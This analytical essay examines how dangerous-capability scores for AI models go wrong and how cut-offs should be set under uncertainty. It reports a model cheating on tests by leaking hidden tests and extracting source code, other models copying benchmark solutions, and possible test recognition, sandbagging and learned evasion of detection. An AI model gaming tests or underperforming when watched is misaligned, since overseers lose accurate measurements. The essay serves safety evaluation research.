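Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model can use on each attempt. If the limit is too low, the model runs out partway through and the attempt counts as a failure. This affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take.

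No model finished AISI's cyber range The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed 22 steps on average with a limit of 100 million tokens, and its score was still rising when it reached that limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern in seven earlier models across two ranges.

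According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, and warns that such a change could take a model across a capability threshold. In this example, each doubling adds a little over 5 points, so another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. A cut-off at a 20% success rate would therefore have no clear meaning unless the developer also specified the token limit.

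The token limit also affects estimates of progress. For the strongest models, AISI estimates an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The growth trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The earlier estimate that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months used the lower limit, so its close match with the pace of software progress may partly result from that limit. But a higher limit could also change the software estimate.

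Evaluators can check for this problem by running the test with several token limits and plotting the scores. If the curve is still rising at the highest limit, the score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A newer version of Mythos Preview leveled off on The Last Ones before 100 million tokens, at a high but not perfect score. But a flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because a poor harness can also stop it from benefiting from more tokens.

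This check becomes expensive because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each. Attempts with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 each on average, and none cost as much as $60. For time horizons, AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens. It accepts a score that is too low so that it can calculate the score and compare it across models.

A sensible token limit for a threshold depends on the attacker in the harm scenario. A state could afford billions of tokens for one important target, while a petty criminal might give up after spending a few hundred dollars. Irregular, which worked with AISI on the study, suggests reporting the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed). At $10 per attempt, a model with a seemingly reassuring 5% success rate costs $200 per success, which many criminals could afford.

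### When a refusal looks like inability

Refusals usually make a hazard score too low. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave each model three attempts at each of the 39 challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking problems from security competitions. GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts and succeeded in the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 and scored zero. Yet on a test of investigating attacks from security logs, which needs much of the same knowledge, GPT‑5.6 Sol earned 91.4% of the points and Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4%.

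Two smaller models in Sol's family, Terra and Luna, scored 65.8% and 79.5% on Cybench because they refused less. A 50% cut-off would have placed both above the line and the family's strongest model below it.

Leaving out the refused attempts raises Sol's score from 9.4% to 100%, but the higher score is hardly more useful. Sol succeeded in all 11 of its remaining attempts, and Terra in 77 of 78. Sol's 11 attempts may have involved challenges that were easier or looked less like real attacks, so they do not show how Sol would have done on the other 106.

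SecureBio, an organisation that builds biology tests for AI models, had the same difficulty when it tested two pre-release versions of GPT‑5.5 in April 2026. The later version scored 64.7% on SecureBio's test of practical work with dangerous human pathogens and refused almost no questions. The much older Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of them, and the ones it did answer may well have been easier.

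Refusals can also be hard to identify. In SecureBio's tests of protein design, GPT‑5.5 often declined the task, offered a harmless alternative and then gave information that answered part of the original question. In one task it stated a refusal in every run and still earned some of the points. Evaluators who exclude all such runs discard evidence of what the model can do, but keeping them all mixes full attempts with partial ones.

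Testing a version of the model without the refusals is better. OpenAI switched off its biology filter for SecureBio and gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version of GPT‑5.6 Sol. Only the developer of a closed model can provide such a version, so independent researchers such as Kassianik and colleagues often have to test whatever the public service allows. Switching off the filter may not be enough, since GPT‑5.5 still refused many of the protein-design tasks without it. Removing those refusals requires the developer to change the model itself, which can also change its ability.

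### Answers seen in training

Contamination makes a score too high, because a model that has seen the answers can recall them instead of solving the problem. OpenAI found many signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that it had used to track progress under its *Preparedness Framework*. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests.

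SWE-bench Verified's problems come from public projects, so the original repairs are available online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT‑5 to test GPT‑5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce original repairs or exact details of some problem descriptions. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

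GPT‑5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting whose name the description never mentioned. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. This suggests that contamination affected the scores, although it doesn't show by how much.

Contamination is a slightly different problem in hazard tests. A model that has memorised a published exploit can give it to an attacker, so the ability is real. But the attacker could also have found the exploit online, which means the uplift may be small. The result is also weak evidence about whether the model could attack a flaw that nobody has written about.

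Evaluators can write new problems and keep them private, as OpenAI did when it replaced ExploitBench with more recent browser flaws. Private tests cost more, outsiders cannot check them, and new models may eventually train on discussions of similar problems. A cheaper check is to withhold the information needed for an answer. Kassianik and colleagues gave models the questions from their log-investigation test but no tools to read the logs. Some models still got a substantial number right, so the high defensive scores of Sol and Fable 5 may also be partly inflated.

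### Tasks that are broken

A test can also fail a model that has done the job correctly. In the same audit, OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%. About a third of the 138 had hidden tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In almost a fifth, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

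OpenAI chose the 138 because models struggled with them, so the share of faulty problems in the rest is probably lower. But the faulty problems among the 138 alone make up about 82 of the 500. A model that failed these 82 and solved every other problem would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This could look like a slowdown in models' improvement when they were in fact approaching the highest score the test allowed.

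OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. Some have tests that are too strict, as before, which can lower a score. Others have tests that miss part of the requested work, so an incomplete repair can pass and raise the score.

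The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The score alone doesn't show whether the model guessed requirements that the descriptions left out, remembered the original repairs or benefited from lenient tests.

The remedy is to check the tasks by hand, which is slow, and reviewers can disagree. Software agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be. Hazard tests are harder to audit because few people have the expertise to check a virology question, and developers keep many of the questions secret. OpenAI's two audits covered programming benchmarks that thousands of people could inspect, and the faults still lasted for months or years.

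### One model with three time horizons

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro from the change history in the project's files. METR found so much cheating by GPT‑5.6 Sol that it could not settle on a score.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is a person's working time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

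Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol attempted more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR fits a curve to the results, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^k)

When the task length equals the horizon, the chance of success is one half. The number k determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

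METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

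The way cheating attempts are scored can change the estimated horizon a lot. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, of which it honestly succeeds in three, honestly fails in four and cheats in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% (three out of seven) if the cheating attempts are left out. With k set to 1, these rates correspond to horizons of 8.6, 30 and 15 hours. The horizons would be even further apart if success fell off more slowly with task length.

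METR's real estimates differed by far more. The last column below applies an imaginary cut-off at 40 hours.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Result with a cut-off at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, but very uncertain |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – | Above |

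A developer using this cut-off would apply safeguards to Sol under two of the rules but not the third, although the model and its attempts are the same each time. Even the result under the usual rule is somewhat uncertain, because its interval reaches 40 hours.

None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have done the task honestly, which may be false if it cheated only because that was easier. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out assumes that Sol would have done about as well on them as on the rest, but a model may cheat mostly when a task is too hard. It also left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The figures of 71 and 270 hours are much longer than any task in the set, so they depend on extending the curve far beyond the data.

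METR may also have missed some cheating, which would count as success under all three rules, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so it could tell them more firmly what they may not do. But then the score would partly depend on how well a model follows instructions.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a reliable measure of Sol's ability. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. It also judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication because it contained confidential information, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

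When a model cheats on a programming task by getting hold of the hidden tests, the cheating is itself evidence relevant to a cyber threshold. The model has to notice a weakness in a computer system and use it to reach something it is not supposed to see, which is much of what hacking involves. An evaluator who records only a failed task loses this information, so it would make more sense to mark the task as failed and report the break-in separately.

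### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave more cautiously in the test, or do worse on purpose, and its hazard score would then be too low.

But a model that recognises a test will not necessarily score lower, because it may try harder, or look for the hidden tests as Sol did. Neither METR's evaluation nor the *International AI Safety Report* quantifies the effect on hazard scores.

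Evaluators can make tests more realistic, compare results across settings, and read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's reasoning and says it avoids training models on whether that reasoning looks acceptable, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, but warned that a future model with far fewer visible problems might have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour in a test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developer trained and monitored the model.

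### Do companies' reports support their conclusions?

Because a score can go wrong in so many ways, a developer needs to explain why its results justify its decision. In 2025 a critic examined the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that the companies mostly failed to do this.

OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet the company said only that its models were close to its High level and did not explain why o3 was still below it. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, but mostly did not say what result would have changed its mind.

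The critic also argued that the companies had put too little effort into elicitation. Anthropic reported that an older Claude model scored 0.21 on a selection of AI research tasks, while METR had earlier reported 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of this kind and later recalculated it as about 0.72, after allowing for several attempts at each task.

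One reader replied that companies are right to demand very high scores before they call a model dangerous, because most tests are short and self-contained, while real projects require a person to remember months of work and learn along the way. A model could beat experts on every question in a test and still be of little use for such a project. On this view, weak elicitation also matters less, because even a perfect score would be weak evidence of real danger. This reader still thought Anthropic should explain its reasoning. Another reader asked who should decide what counts as a good evaluation. A third agreed with the criticism of elicitation and claimed to have already used Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws.

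The first reply is a good argument against treating a high quiz score as proof of danger, and the laboratory trial with novices later gave it some support. But the reply does not answer the main complaint. A company that thinks its tests exaggerate the danger can say so and name the further result that would persuade it the danger is real. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell a carefully chosen high threshold from one that rises whenever a model approaches it.

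Some later reports are more informative, such as Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 and OpenAI's account of its decision on Astra, although OpenAI still did not name a cut-off.

### Errors that affect only hazard tests

Any of these confounders can put a model on the wrong side of an absolute cut-off, but not all of them make hazard look separate from general competence. Harness, computing budget, contamination, faulty tasks and cheating affect ordinary benchmarks too. Refusals mostly affect hazard tests, as would deliberate underperformance by a model that recognised that it was being tested for dangerous skills.

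Suppose a model's true scores are 80% on a general benchmark and 70% on a hazard test. If a tenth of the tasks in both tests are impossible to pass, the scores fall to 72% and 63%, and the gap between them shrinks only from 10 points to 9. If the model instead refuses four in ten of the hazard tasks, its hazard score falls to 42% and the gap grows to 38 points, so the model would seem to lack hazardous skill that it has.

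Errors that affect both tests cancel out only if they are about equally large in each. Computing budget often affects the two tests unequally. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million added only about 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while scores on the cyber tasks kept rising up to 50 million tokens. Raising the limit on both tests would therefore make an unchanged model seem more specialized in hacking. Contamination may make a model seem less specialized, because general benchmarks are often public while many hazard tests are private.

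Evaluators can reduce these differences by using the same harness and scoring rules for both tests and by checking several token limits. That would not help with refusals, since ordinary questions rarely trigger them. Sol scored only 9.4% on Cybench, but it succeeded in all 11 attempts it did not refuse, which suggests that it had the skill. From the score alone, Sol could be mistaken for a model whose developer had successfully kept hacking out of its training.

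## Where should the line go when the score is uncertain?

Better tests can reduce these errors but can't remove them, so any cut-off will misclassify some models. A developer may release a dangerous model without safeguards, or restrict a harmless one and obstruct people with legitimate work. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models but also restricts more harmless ones. The right cut-off depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

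### Weighing the two mistakes

Call the cost of missing a dangerous model L and the cost of restricting a harmless one C, and let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. If the developer does not restrict the model, the expected cost is p × L. If it does, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Restricting is the cheaper choice when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

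If restricting a safe model is as bad as missing a dangerous one, the developer should restrict any model that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If missing a dangerous model is 9 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict any model with at least a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

Other fields use the same rule. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) proves it for medical screening. If missing a sick patient is twice as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act once the probability of disease reaches one third. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) applies the rule to approving production processes and notes that guard bands, the safety margins factories already use, are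 rough versions of it.

Nobody has good figures for L or C in AI, and costs such as deaths and delayed research are hard to express in one unit. But the rule separates disagreement about how likely a model is to be dangerous, which more testing could settle, from disagreement about how bad each mistake would be, which testing could not settle.

### A cut-off below the danger level

Suppose a model is dangerous if its true hazard score is 60 or more, and the test has a standard error of 5. Repeated tests of the same model would scatter around its true score in a bell curve, with about two thirds of the results within 5 points. If the developer knows nothing else about the model, the same bell curve, centered on the measured score, describes where the true score is likely to be.

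If L is 99 times C, restriction should start where the probability of a true score above 60 reaches 1%. If measurement error follows a bell curve, that happens at a measured score of 48.4, which is 2.326 standard errors below 60. If L is 9 times C, the required probability is 10%, and the cut-off is 53.6, or 1.282 standard errors below 60. The next table shows how these cut-offs affect a slightly dangerous model and a clearly harmless one.

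| Cut-off | Chance of missing a model truly at 61 | Chance of restricting a model truly at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (L = C) | 42% | 2% |
| 53.6 (L = 9C) | 7% | 24% |
| 48.4 (L = 99C) | 0.6% | 63% |

When the test is this imprecise, a more cautious threshold wrongly flags many more models that lack the dangerous capability. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) found the same trade-off in manufacturing. As false approvals were penalized more heavily relative to false rejections, the rule approved fewer bad processes and rejected more good ones. False rejections rose most for processes near the limit.

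No cut-off can reliably separate models that are nearly equal. Suppose two models have true scores of 59 and 61, and each is tested once, with independent errors and a standard error of 5. The difference between their measured scores then has a standard error of about 7.1 (5 × √2), and the weaker model scores higher about 39% of the time. If both models attempt the same tasks, they share some of the error, so the weaker model scores higher less often.

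A more precise test helps far more than a different cut-off. At L = 99C, halving the standard error to 2.5 raises the score at which restriction starts from 48.4 to 54.2. The chance of restricting the harmless model at 50 falls from 63% to 5%, and the chance of missing the dangerous one at 61 also falls. If the error comes only from the choice of tasks, halving it requires four times as many tasks.

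### What similar models add

A developer usually has some evidence before the test begins, such as the scores of earlier models with similar general ability. Suppose those scores predict a true score of 50 for the new model, and the prediction and the test each have a standard error of 5 points. The two then deserve equal weight, so a measured score of 60 gives a best estimate of 55, with a standard error of about 3.5.

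| True score that similar models suggest | Restriction starts at (L = 99C) | Restriction starts at (L = 9C) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 48.4 | 53.6 |
| 50 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| 58 | 45.6 | 52.9 |

One of these cut-offs, 60.9, is above the danger level. If we expect a score of 50 based on similar models and the new model scores 60, the probability that it is dangerous is only about 8%, because the high score is more likely to be due to luck than to the model being so much more capable than similar ones.

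General ability is more useful here than in the subtraction discussed earlier, because it helps the developer estimate a model's hazardous skill instead of removing part of that skill from the score. But the prediction can mislead because it discounts an unexpectedly high score, which is what a model with extra training in hacking or virology would produce. A developer that wants to release a model also has an incentive to compare it with weak models.

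The cut-offs in the table are based on errors being equally likely in both directions, but refusals and weak elicitation mostly push scores down. A developer that believes its test scores are 4 points too low should lower every cut-off by 4 points.

### What it takes to rule a capability out

A model's failure in a test is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have passed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from the research lab of the security company APIsec, works out how reassuring a failure is by stating the cost rule in odds, where a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Under this rule, a developer can release the model without restrictions once the odds of danger are no higher than C/L. Each test result multiplies those odds by how likely the result is for a dangerous model, divided by how likely it is for a safe one.

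One of Kaur's invented examples is a red-team campaign, in which experts try to get harmful output from a model. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign multiplies the odds of danger by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If the odds start even, one failed campaign is just enough when L is 9 times C. When L is 99 times C, the developer needs three, because two lower the odds only to 1 to 81, and they must be no higher than 1 to 99.

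If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure cuts the odds by only a third, and the developer would need twelve failed campaigns instead of three. A high success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a red-team method good evidence. Each campaign also has to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no information carried over from earlier campaigns, so a hundred prompts that build on one another count as one trial.

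To measure how often a test detects a dangerous capability, evaluators need a positive control, a model they know has that capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. That rate would be too optimistic if the model under test recognised the evaluation and deliberately underperformed.

Automated tests of rare behaviour need very large samples. Kaur compares two possibilities, that a model produces harmful output at a given rate or at half that rate. If L is 100 times C and the two are equally likely at the start, accepting the lower rate takes 915 harmless answers in a row when the higher rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has only 520. The calculation is better suited to tests of what a model tends to do than to tests of skill, where one working exploit can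 show that the model has the skill.

### How often tests miss a crossing

The cost rule applies to one model at one point in time. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled a series of increasingly capable models and asked how late evaluators would notice that one had crossed a threshold.

They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has demonstrated, so it can be too low but never too high. If evaluators detect dangerous capabilities at a rate r per unit of danger, the chance that they have still missed the crossing when the true level is d units past the threshold is:

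chance of a miss = e^(−r × d)

The numbers are illustrative. With moderately sensitive tests over the whole scale, evaluators have a just under 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether. A rate of 0.5 gives roughly this figure, since e^(−0.5 × 5) is about 8%. When evaluators notice the crossing, they are late by 1.5 units of danger on average.

If the tests become much weaker above level 6, perhaps because nobody has funded harder ones, the chance of a miss rises to 40%. The average delay falls slightly, to 1.27 units, but only because it excludes crossings that evaluators never notice. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, evaluators miss more than 80% of crossings. Tests four times as sensitive up to level 6 would reduce the chance of a miss in the first case from 40% to about 10%.

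A developer should therefore be wary of setting a cut-off near the top of what its tests can measure. A lower cut-off gives evaluators more chances to notice that a model has crossed it while their tests still work. But Bova and colleagues warn against putting all the effort into tests at the threshold, because evaluators would not see models approaching it and would have little time to prepare. They recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for higher levels.

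They expect competition to make this harder, since competing companies have little time to build tests for dangers that no AI system yet poses. Companies under deadline pressure may also dismiss a real warning as a false alarm. The mathematical model leaves out false alarms and counts only the mistake that leads to loss L, so on its own it would always favour a lower cut-off.

### Precautionary classification in practice

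When a company can't rule out that a model is above a threshold and so treats it as above, the company is in effect applying the cost rule. However, in the decisions below, no company gave values for L, C or the probability of danger.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, which is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Its earlier models had only ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic theft. Anthropic's policy required the higher standard for a model that had reached a threshold, and also for one that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. The second condition works like a guard band below the threshold, though Anthropic didn't specify its width.

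Anthropic cited the fact that Opus 4 did clearly better on key tests than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had not needed ASL-3. The company could therefore no longer rule out that the new model needed ASL-3. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky. The company worried that it might help a novice terrorist build a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could. TIME added that Anthropic could relax the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Being able to reverse the decision lowers C, which makes it reasonable to restrict a model on weaker evidence.

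Later in 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use a computer, High for biology as a precaution. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI did the same for GPT‑5, while saying that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. They also report that GPT‑5 scored about 41% on the Virology Capabilities Test, nearly twice the experts' average, and reached the top of the scale on long questions about every stage of making a biological threat. Because GPT‑5 scored so high on those questions, OpenAI could no longer use them to show that the model was below the threshold.

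In February 2026, GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In an outside test reported by Anterola and colleagues, it did not finish the cyber range The Last Ones in any of ten attempts and completed about 11 of the 32 steps on average. Ten failures do not rule out that the model could sometimes finish. A model that finishes the range one time in ten would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, and even a true success rate of 26% would be just compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT‑5.5, which finished the range in two of ten attempts. The early classification therefore put safeguards in place before OpenAI had a model that could finish the range, although OpenAI's definition of High does not require finishing it.

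In September 2026, Anthropic applied two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons to Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic (2026) treated the model as CB‑1, able to help people with basic training make known weapons, because it was about as capable as earlier models in that category. It judged the model to be below CB‑2, which concerns novel weapons, mainly because experts who tried to use the model for this kind of work found important weaknesses. The model struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on the abstracts of papers, and made errors that users outside the field did not notice.

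These weaknesses are better evidence than a low score because they explain why the model could not replace a scarce specialist. But Anthropic has no model known to be above CB‑2 to use as a positive control, so it cannot check whether the same experts would recognise one. It also placed Opus 5.5 under wider biology safeguards than Opus 5, restricting some research that could be used for good or harm. A limited restriction has a lower C than treating the model as fully CB‑2, so the developer can justify it at a lower probability of danger.

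### Does "cannot rule out" cover every strong model?

Precautionary classification may eventually cover every capable model, and the label would then no longer distinguish between them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied this kind of classification to its strongest model. By October 2026, Anthropic also treated Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for tasks such as summarising text in bulk, as CB‑1 after running only automated tests.

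This may be right, because a threshold marks a fixed level of danger, and if cheap models now exceed it, they need safeguards too. It would be a mistake if many of these models were below that level and stayed in the category only because nobody could prove they were below it. On four relevant automated tests, Haiku 5.5 scored about as well as or better than Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also treats as CB‑1. Putting both in the same category is therefore consistent, but the scores don't show that either model could help a novice build a weapon. If Anthropic classifies each new model by comparing it with an earlier one, the uncertainty about the first model passes to all the later ones.

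Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover nearly every model, because no finite test can bring the probability of danger to zero. Under the cost rule, the developer has to say what probability is low enough. It could then release a model with a 0.5% probability of being dangerous and restrict one with a 5% probability, even though it could not rule out danger in either case. The companies' explanations would be much easier to check if they included even a rough probability.

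Some of the uncertainty about whether a model crosses a threshold comes from the threshold's wording, and more testing will not resolve it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB‑1. It also said that on a very literal reading of CB‑2, many existing models already give "significant help" to people developing novel weapons. Anthropic thinks this reading misses the risk it cares about and plans to revise the wording.

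The higher threshold still separates models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's index of general capability, close to the 169.12 of Opus 5.5, but Anthropic judged it well below Opus 5.5 at the skills needed for novel weapons and gave it narrower safeguards. A company can therefore keep a low threshold that covers most strong models and reserve the more burdensome restrictions for a higher one. This works as long as the safeguards at the low threshold are light enough for ordinary users.

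### From capability to expected harm

None of the companies has put a figure on L. Anterola and colleagues try to estimate it for misuse, by calculating how much harm a model would add in a year. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

For each type, they subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They then add up the differences and multiply the total by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. That number is 1 for public access and 2 for downloadable weights, because users can copy a downloaded model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

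The cyber version starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, choosing the numbers so that they add up to the total. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, or $100 billion a year.

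They then assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview increases attempts by 10% and that 60% of the added attempts succeed, because Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 tries. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. All ten types together come to $67.9 billion for a model with public access.

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
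| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues estimated the multipliers, the success rates and the added attempts themselves. The multiplier for vetted customers rises with the attacker's skill, since a petty criminal would rarely pass an identity check but a state could pose as a legitimate business. They compare their yearly totals with the $1 billion in California's law, although the law refers to a single incident. To keep the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. They present this as a target for auditors to check and do not claim that any existing access programme meets it.

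Moving this model from public access to vetted customers would prevent about $67.6 billion of harm a year. If that is L, the earlier cost ratio of 99 implies that restricting a harmless model costs about $0.7 billion a year, and the ratio of 9 implies about $7.5 billion. Someone who thinks the lost benefits would be larger should require a higher probability of danger before restricting the model.

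### How much the cyber estimate depends on its assumptions

The total depends little on the hacking ability that the cyber range measures. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common, low-skill crimes such as phishing. Even if the model had never finished the range, the estimate would be about $49.9 billion, so publicly available models would exceed the $1 billion reference long before they could attack a whole network. Used as a release rule, the calculation would cover even more models than "cannot rule out" does.

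The estimate also leaves out defenders, who can use the same model to block phishing and fix software. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defenders offset three quarters of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Even if they offset all of it, about $18 billion would remain, mostly from skilled attacks on large companies.

This remainder is sensitive to other assumptions. The $12 billion for ransomware on large companies counts only the new attempts. If the 50,000 existing attempts also succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, the added harm would be $32 billion. But Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4% instead of 60%. At that rate, the new attempts would add only about $1.7 billion. The researchers acknowledge the sevenfold disagreement between their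 two methods but don't resolve it.

They therefore propose a minimum threshold for cyber that doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. A model would need stronger safeguards as soon as it could finish The Last Ones at all, with a limit of 100 million tokens and a fixed harness. No model had done so before 2026, and they argue that a line between never and sometimes succeeding is harder to dispute than one at, say, a 5% success rate.

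The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. This doesn't work because, with the type of interval it uses, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts would be enough, and a model would be far more likely to cross the line in a hundred attempts than in ten. The proposal also fixes the number of attempts in advance, which makes results comparable but still lets a single run decide. That may be acceptable if L is much greater than C, since a model that can finish the range once can probably do it again.

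### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but decline to estimate its values. In cyber, a wrong estimate will eventually conflict with records of real breaches. Experts can guess the number of biological attacks attempted, the chance of success and the harm, but sophisticated attacks are so rare that there are almost no records to check those guesses against.

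The formula treats an attack as a series of stages, from planning and obtaining materials to delivery, and multiplies the chances of passing each one. Models help most with planning, where information is the main obstacle. The later stages depend more on materials, equipment and practical skill, which Anterola and colleagues regard as the main protection today. They warn that this protection is weakening as software for designing biological molecules improves and laboratories become more automated. It is also weaker than it looks if an attacker who fails at one stage can try a different route.

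They argue that further gains in planning would hardly change the risk while the later stages remain so difficult. This follows from their formula only if attackers already plan well without a model. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of planning successfully and a 1% chance of completing everything else, so the whole attack has a 0.4% chance of success. A model that raises the first figure to 80% doubles the total to 0.8%. The attack would still almost certainly fail, but the expected harm would double, which matters for a weapon that could kill millions.

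The available tests don't establish how much models help with a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues found no test that is hard enough for current models, has been validated by outside groups, and covers every stage. Models can still improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it covers only part of the process.

Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Written plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Experts then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and Anterola and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so both the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and the fall to Opus 4.6 could be due to chance. Without a standard error, nobody can calculate how far below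 2 the cut-off should be.

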